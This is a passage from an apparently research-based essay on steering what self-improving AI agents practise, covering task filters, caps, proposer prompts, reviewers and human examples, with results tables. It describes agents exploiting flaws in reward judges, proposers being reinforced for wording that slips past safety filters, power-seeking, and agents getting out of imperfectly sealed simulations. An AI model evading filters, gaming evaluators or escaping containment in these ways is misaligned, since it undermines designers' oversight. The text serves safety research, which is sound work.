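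People would label a sample from each stage without knowing which stage or group it came from. Hazard, power-relevance and any motives the model states for seeking power need separate labels. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, has definitions that could be adapted. It counts an action as power-seeking if it mainly aims at control or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if it mainly aims to avoid an imminent loss. The researchers would also test saved copies of the model at regular intervals for hazardous abilities and refusals, without feeding the results back into training.

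Researchers need several runs, even if they sample many tasks from each, because early luck can send two copies of the same agent in different directions. Suppose the change in hazardous share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. To detect an average difference of 2 points between two groups of runs, with the same 5% test and 80% power as before, the researchers would need at least seven runs in each group.

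The random group would show how much of any shift comes from the structure of the tasks. If that group also spent more and more steps getting into accounts because other tasks required it, the selection signal wouldn't be the cause. If the hazardous share rose only under learning progress, the researchers could repeat those runs with feedback on the hazardous tasks delayed to match feedback on the harmless ones. If the shift then disappeared, it would have come from quick feedback rather than anything particular to hazardous skills.

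## Redirecting practice without extrinsic rewards

If an agent practices break-ins more and more, designers can change how it chooses what to practice rather than add an extrinsic reward for practicing something else. In the order of the practice loop, they can limit the agent's world, choose which outcomes count as goals, instruct the proposer, exclude or down-weight proposals, and anchor the agent's choices to human examples.

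### Changing a choice or paying for a result

Some methods that appear to steer practice are actually extrinsic rewards. Researchers can check a method by calculating the reward for each attempt in a log of finished attempts, with and without the intervention. If the rewards differ, the intervention rewards the agent for results the designers prefer. Otherwise, it can affect only what the agent attempts next.

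In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a simulated cheetah from flipping over. With only METRA, an intrinsic reward for moving far in many distinguishable directions, the cheetah flipped in more than 70% of episodes. The researchers then used a model that matches images to text to classify each view of the cheetah as closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over", and multiplied the intrinsic reward by 1 for standing and 0 for flipping. Flips became rare, and the cheetah still covered a similar range of ground.

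This works, but it changes the reward. A movement that ended in a flip might have received 0.8 and now receives 0. OMNI also uses a small multiplier, but applies it to the chance of choosing a task, so an agent that completes a "boring" task still earns the full reward of 1.

Rewarding an agent for results also lets it exploit errors in how those results are judged. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) adjusts the intrinsic reward with a network trained on videos of wanted and unwanted behavior. When Yang and colleagues tested this method, the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes. They found that the network used the color of the ground to tell the two postures apart, so it gave high scores to some flips it hadn't seen before.

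Other methods pay more openly. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add a reward learned from preferences to the reward for diverse skills:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{human}} + r_{\text{skill}}.$$

They report that a higher $\alpha$ generally gives skills that fit the preferences better but vary less. Most of the preferences came from a formula used in place of a person. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), people label behaviors such as running and jumping, and the system learns a reward from the labels.

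In self-play, the log also has to cover the proposer, because the proposer earns its reward by writing problems. Dropping a hazardous proposal before anyone scores it changes no reward, but scoring it −1 gives the proposer an incentive to avoid such problems. CompassPlay's reference set therefore acts as an extrinsic reward for the proposer, even though the solver's reward stays the same.

For agents that don't choose explicit goals, deciding which outcomes count is the same as writing the reward. When Ji and colleagues decided that only the inventory would count toward empowerment, they also decided that the agent would be rewarded for gathering but not for walking.

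| Intervention | Do rewards for the same attempts change? |
|---|---|
| Remove an action or a network connection | No |
| Take a goal off the menu | No |
| Change which variables empowerment counts | Yes |
| Add a safety policy to the proposer's prompt | No |
| Exclude, cap or down-weight tasks | No, unless the proposer loses reward for them |
| Show the proposer human examples | No |
| Pay the proposer for resembling the examples | Yes |
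| Multiply or add a judgment of the result | Yes |

### Limiting the world and the menu

Designers can prevent an agent from practicing a skill by removing something the skill requires from the environment, but this also blocks harmless skills that require the same thing. If designers delete the sword recipe from Crafter, the agent can't make a sword under any goal. If they only remove swords from the list of goals, the agent can still make one while pursuing another goal, and hindsight relabeling could teach it how. However, an agent without a network connection can't practice attacking other computers, and it also can't learn to fix a broken connection.

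Designers can instead leave the environment unchanged and influence which part of the goal space the agent explores. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) describes a system called HOLMES that does this. HOLMES searches for patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Lenia's simple local rules produce shapes that can resemble swimming creatures or spreading stripes.

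1. A neural network describes the final picture from each experiment with a short list of numbers.
2. The system picks a new combination of those numbers as its goal.
3. It finds the earlier experiment that came closest, changes its settings at random and runs the result.
4. When the network stops getting better at describing its pictures, the system sorts them into two groups and gives each group a network of its own, and so a goal space of its own.

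Without guidance, HOLMES chooses evenly among the groups. In the guided version, it pauses after each split so someone can score the groups, then favors those with higher scores. The scores change which goal space it explores but don't reward any pattern it finds, so this is steering in the strict sense.

Etcheverry and colleagues simulated two users. One wanted varied compact, creature-like patterns, and the other wanted varied patterns that spread without limit. In each run of 5,000 experiments, the simulated user gave about six scores on each of 11 occasions. Over ten runs for each user, this guidance increased variety within the user's preferred kind of pattern.

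About 66 scores for 5,000 experiments is very little feedback, and all of it came from a classifier that counted the preferred patterns in each group. The scores therefore weren't affected by fatigue or changes of mind, as a person's might be. A person did help with the evaluation by judging which measures of variety matched human intuition. The results are counts of distinct patterns, so they don't show how much of the search went to each kind.

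Using HOLMES to avoid hazards would be harder than using it to find favorites. Its formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every group a probability above zero, so even the lowest-scoring group gets some experiments. A person looking at a few sample pictures might also miss a hazardous pattern in an otherwise harmless group.

Designers can also misjudge what a goal space will encourage. Etcheverry and colleagues designed one by hand to describe textures in general, and the search filled it with vertical stripes of every width. These counted as highly diverse by that measure but monotonous by others. A goal space meant to cover network maintenance could similarly lead an agent to practice many variations of one task, such as resetting passwords.

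### Instructing the proposer

Where a language model proposes the tasks, the easiest intervention is to add a sentence to its prompt. *SKILLHARNESS* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety policy to an agent that explores websites and desktop programs and saves what it learns as skills. GPT-5.4 proposes the exploration goals based on the current screen, the saved skills, the kinds of ability the library still lacks, and the policy. The policy's rules for GitLab, a site for managing code, forbid deleting any project or making a coworker a project owner without authorization. The rule about ownership restricts a power-relevant skill, since owners control who else gets access.

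The policy keeps working after the agent has chosen a goal. A language model uses it to judge each attempt, and the system turns the risks it notices into conditions that the agent must check before reusing a skill. Chen and colleagues counted how many saved skills broke the rules of a benchmark for web agents:

| Method | Who chose the practice tasks | Unsafe skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillHarness | The agent | 1 of 46 (2.2%) |
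| SkillWeaver | The agent | 17 of 39 (43.6%) |
| ASI | The researchers | 12 of 16 (75.0%) |

All three methods received the same policies, so access to a policy doesn't explain the gap. But SkillHarness differs from the others in several ways, and no experiment removes the policy from the proposer alone. When the researchers removed the whole system of conditions and lessons attached to skills, the rate of successful attacks on the agent rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, which suggests that much of the protection comes after the task is chosen.

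The count also covers only saved skills, not proposed goals. The table would look the same if the proposer had suggested hazardous goals as often as before and later checks had removed the hazards. It is unclear who did the counting, because the main text describes a manual review and the appendix describes analysis by a language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that kinds of risk the agent never encountered during learning can still get past its safeguards.

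A fixed policy can't respond to what happens during training. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside reviewer to two self-play systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the second of which treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The reviewer is a language model that comments on the proposed problems, the solver's reasoning and answers, and the success rates. It may point out a risk or an error but may not supply a solution. Another model condenses the comments into the prompts that the proposer and solver receive at the next step, while the rewards stay the same.

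The researchers compared this with a fixed safety prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got past each model, averaged over three tests.

| System and model size | Before self-play | Self-play alone | With fixed prompt | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding, 3 billion | 15.6 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Absolute Zero, general, 7 billion | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
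| Absolute Zero, coding, 7 billion | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| Absolute Zero, coding, 14 billion | 13.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 20.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 19.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

The fixed prompt helped a little in every case, and the reviewer helped more. The loss in ability was small and uneven. Compared with self-play alone, the 7-billion-parameter coding model lost 1.6 points in mathematics and gained 1.5 in coding. The reviewer brought nearly the full benefit when it checked only 30% to 40% of the material.

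This is good evidence that instructions can protect safety during self-play without a change in rewards, but weaker evidence that they redirect practice. The solver received the comments too, and could have learned caution from them while working on the same problems as before. Shi and colleagues don't report what the problems were about. Removing the comments on proposed problems lowered performance by 5.2%, averaged over five measures of ability and safety, while removing the feedback on success rates lowered it by 14.3%.

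### Excluding tasks or giving them less weight

Giving hazardous tasks a small weight seems like a safe compromise, but the weights add up. Suppose an agent can choose among ten permitted tasks, each with a weight of 1, and 1,000 variants of one hazardous task, each with a weight of 0.001. The variants have a combined weight of 1, so they get $1/11$, or about 9%, of practice. With 10,000 variants they get half. In general, $n$ variants of weight $w$ get

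$$\frac{nw}{P + nw}$$

of practice, where $P$ is the total weight of the permitted tasks. To hold 10,000 variants to 1%, each would need a weight of about 0.00001, and the designers would have to lower it again whenever the list grew.

A cap on the whole group avoids this. The system first limits all the variants together to 1% of practice, then divides that share among them. A cap also limits the rebound that a fading skill can cause under learning progress. Exclusion is stricter and gives the group no practice.

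Both methods depend on recognizing the variants. The last column below shows the result when a filter misses one in every hundred hazardous tasks and the missed tasks keep the ordinary weight of 1.

| Hazardous variants | Weight of 0.001 each | Group cap of 1% | Perfect exclusion | Exclusion that misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

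The filter catches 99% of the hazardous tasks, but the agent still spends at least half its time on the 1% that the filter misses. A cap with the same error rate does no better, because the missed tasks fall outside the capped group. Designers could merge near-copies of a task before weighting, so that a thousand variants count as one. This works only if the system can detect that "recover a colleague's password" and "restore access to an account whose owner is away" may be the same exercise.

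These figures apply to an agent that draws from a stored list. If a language model writes one task at a time, the share of hazardous tasks depends on how often the model writes them, not on how many variants are possible. If a fifth of its proposals are hazardous and the filter misses 1% of those, hazardous tasks make up only $0.002/0.802$, or 0.25%, of what gets through.

That share can grow if the proposer is also learning. Even when rejected proposals carry no penalty, those that wrongly pass the filter earn the usual reward for difficulty. Training then reinforces whatever wording got them through, even without a separate reward for evading the filter.

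A safer design reverses the cap by reserving 95% of practice for the ten tasks that people have reviewed. All other tasks, recognized or not, share the remaining 5%, so missed variants can't take up more than that, however many there are. The limit also applies to unfamiliar harmless tasks, so the agent explores much less.

### Anchoring choices to human examples

Showing a proposer examples is another way to keep it close to the kinds of questions people have reviewed. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) introduced R-Few, a version of R-Zero in which the proposer sees zero to five human-written questions each time it writes a new one. When it sees none, it works as it does in R-Zero, which leaves some room for free exploration. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions, so the "minimal" supervision still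 means roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

R-Few was designed to prevent drift in quality. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose later, but the questions also got longer, and longer questions contain more distinct pairs of words whether or not they cover anything new. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on nine reasoning tests before training and 53.7 after R-Zero. After R-Few, it averaged 55.1 with the smaller set of examples and 56.7 with the larger.

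One experiment comes closer to steering the subject of practice. Yu and colleagues trained separate models, each with human questions from a single field such as economics or physics, and tested each model on many fields. Questions from a field tended to help most in that field, although mathematics questions helped widely. They conclude that developers could direct how a model grows by choosing the examples.

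They may be right, but the solver also practices on the human questions directly, so a model could improve at economics without its proposer writing more economics problems. The study doesn't report the subjects of the generated questions, and none of its comparisons removes the human questions from the proposer's prompt while keeping them in the solver's training.

R-Few also combines steering by example with extrinsic rewards. Showing the examples doesn't change any reward, but the solver gets extra reward for correct answers to human-written questions. The paper also describes a bonus for proposals that resemble the examples. This would be an extrinsic reward for the proposer, but the paper's formula for the proposer's reward doesn't include it.

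Examples steer a proposer toward some subjects but don't exclude others. R-Few's prompt even encourages the model to brainstorm freely and not let the examples limit it. A proposer that sees five spreadsheet exercises could write a sixth about opening a locked spreadsheet without the password.

### Why exclusion can still fail

Even a filter that removed every exercise in breaking into someone else's account, without error, would leave the agent practicing most of the skills involved. The agent would still read login pages, write programs that try many inputs until one works, and look up how websites store passwords, all of which are ordinary programming tasks. A simpler example comes from Crafter, where an iron sword takes the same materials and equipment as an iron pickaxe, so an agent that practices making only the pickaxe is one action away from making the sword.

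Through practice, agents can also discover techniques that no one knew to exclude, such as throwing blocks while jumping on the simulated island or riding on boxes in hide-and-seek. SafeEvolve inspects skills after the agent writes them, so it could catch some such techniques, but only if its reviewer recognized the danger.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the term "selective discovery" for the underlying problem of finding the good parts of a search space without ever trying the catastrophic ones. They propose a benchmark for it in which a search program must fill some categories with high-quality solutions and leave others empty. The program fails if it ever produces a good solution in a forbidden category, even by accident. For example, a program searching for pictures of wolves but forbidden to produce dogs would have to find wolves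 without generating anything too much like a dog along the way. They also suggest a simpler version, in which a robot must learn as many different behaviors as possible without trying one that ends in a crash.

Designers can accept that exclusion will be incomplete and make the practice itself harmless. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) recommend realistic simulations, sealed off from the world, for systems whose actions could have serious consequences. An agent that discovers an attack on a simulated network damages only that network. But it keeps the skill when it leaves the simulation, and designers may not seal the simulation completely, as happened in the early trials on the island.

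Periodic ability tests measure a skill directly, so they don't depend on how tasks are named. If a saved copy of the agent suddenly does well on a hidden test of break-ins, the designers can return to an earlier copy and remove the tasks practiced between the two copies. More frequent testing works better, since a tendency can rise and fall between two checks. Testing doesn't help with techniques that no test covers.

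An ordinary test could also miss an agent that has learned all the components of a forbidden skill but hasn't yet combined them. To check for this, testers could give the practiced agent and a fresh copy of the same model an hour each to learn the forbidden task on a sealed computer, then delete both. If the practiced agent learned much faster, the permitted tasks had been teaching the forbidden skill. The island study used a similar comparison with harmless goals. With a forbidden task, the test requires deliberately letting an agent practice something hazardous, so sealing the computer would matter even more than in training.

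### Control and creativity

All these methods restrict a process whose purpose is to find things its designers didn't think of. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this conflict with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the second, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The first society may publish a better way to build weapons along with its other findings, while the second may make very little progress.

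They compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but doesn't specify the products. Their examples from biology include both successes and a failure. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads didn't solve it and did great damage to wildlife. One difference is that breeders inspect every generation and choose again, whereas nobody could recall the toads. This difference might help explain why an ongoing reviewer did better than a fixed prompt in *ANCHOR*, though foxes are very different from language models.

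Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off among safety, speed and novelty, in which a system can't have all three. They would give up speed or novelty in drug discovery and some safety in games and art. They offer this as an argument and don't measure the size of the trade-off. Their proposals for limiting novelty include:

- a maximum distance between a new idea and what the system has already done safely
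- a budget for complexity, so that people can still understand what the system produces
- fixed rules that it may never break

A search restricted to part of its space can still be open-ended, just as someone who may name only odd numbers will never run out.

One reason to accept less novelty is that early safety checks reveal little about what an open-ended system will produce later. Another is that designers can later loosen a curriculum they restricted too much, but they can't withdraw a recipe for a dangerous virus once it is public. In July 2026, Sheth and colleagues published a newer version of their 2025 paper under a firmer title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They argue that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough by themselves and that researchers must examine the risks before anyone deploys such agents on a large scale.

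The 2025 paper also describes views opposed to its own. One is that safety work can wait because current systems are too weak to do much harm. That is still true of walkers on an obstacle course, but no longer true of language models in general, since Fasano and colleagues found in 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Another view is that constraints are futile because open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable. If a system were beyond control, that would be a reason not to run it. But some constraints hold even when others fail. For example, a proposer that doesn't follow its prompt still can't practice on a network that its computer isn't connected to.

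The objection that constraints stifle innovation is harder to answer. Ecoffet and colleagues note that most AI researchers failed to see the potential of deep neural networks for years, and a cautious filter might have excluded them as unpromising. They also note that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet produced people who use birth control and care about justice. In their view, much of what is good about humanity came from departing from the incentives that shaped it. A designer who prevented every such departure could lose the good ones too. But evolution also produced creatures that care nothing for justice, so designers have little reason to expect that an unguided search will depart in a good direction.

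In experiments so far, guidance has reduced diversity fairly little. The cheetah that stopped flipping still explored widely, HOLMES found more variety of the kind its simulated users wanted, and R-Few kept its questions from becoming less varied. Only Hussonnois and colleagues reported a loss of diversity, which came with their preference rewards. In most of these cases, though, the guidance either ruled out behavior that hardly anyone would want or widened a search that was collapsing on its own.

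Computer security would be a harder case, because finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to exploit it. A filter strict enough to exclude practice for attack would also remove much of the practice for defense. Designers who want an agent to learn to defend computers can't rely on exclusion alone. They would have to let it practice attacks in an isolated environment and limit the share of its practice spent on them.
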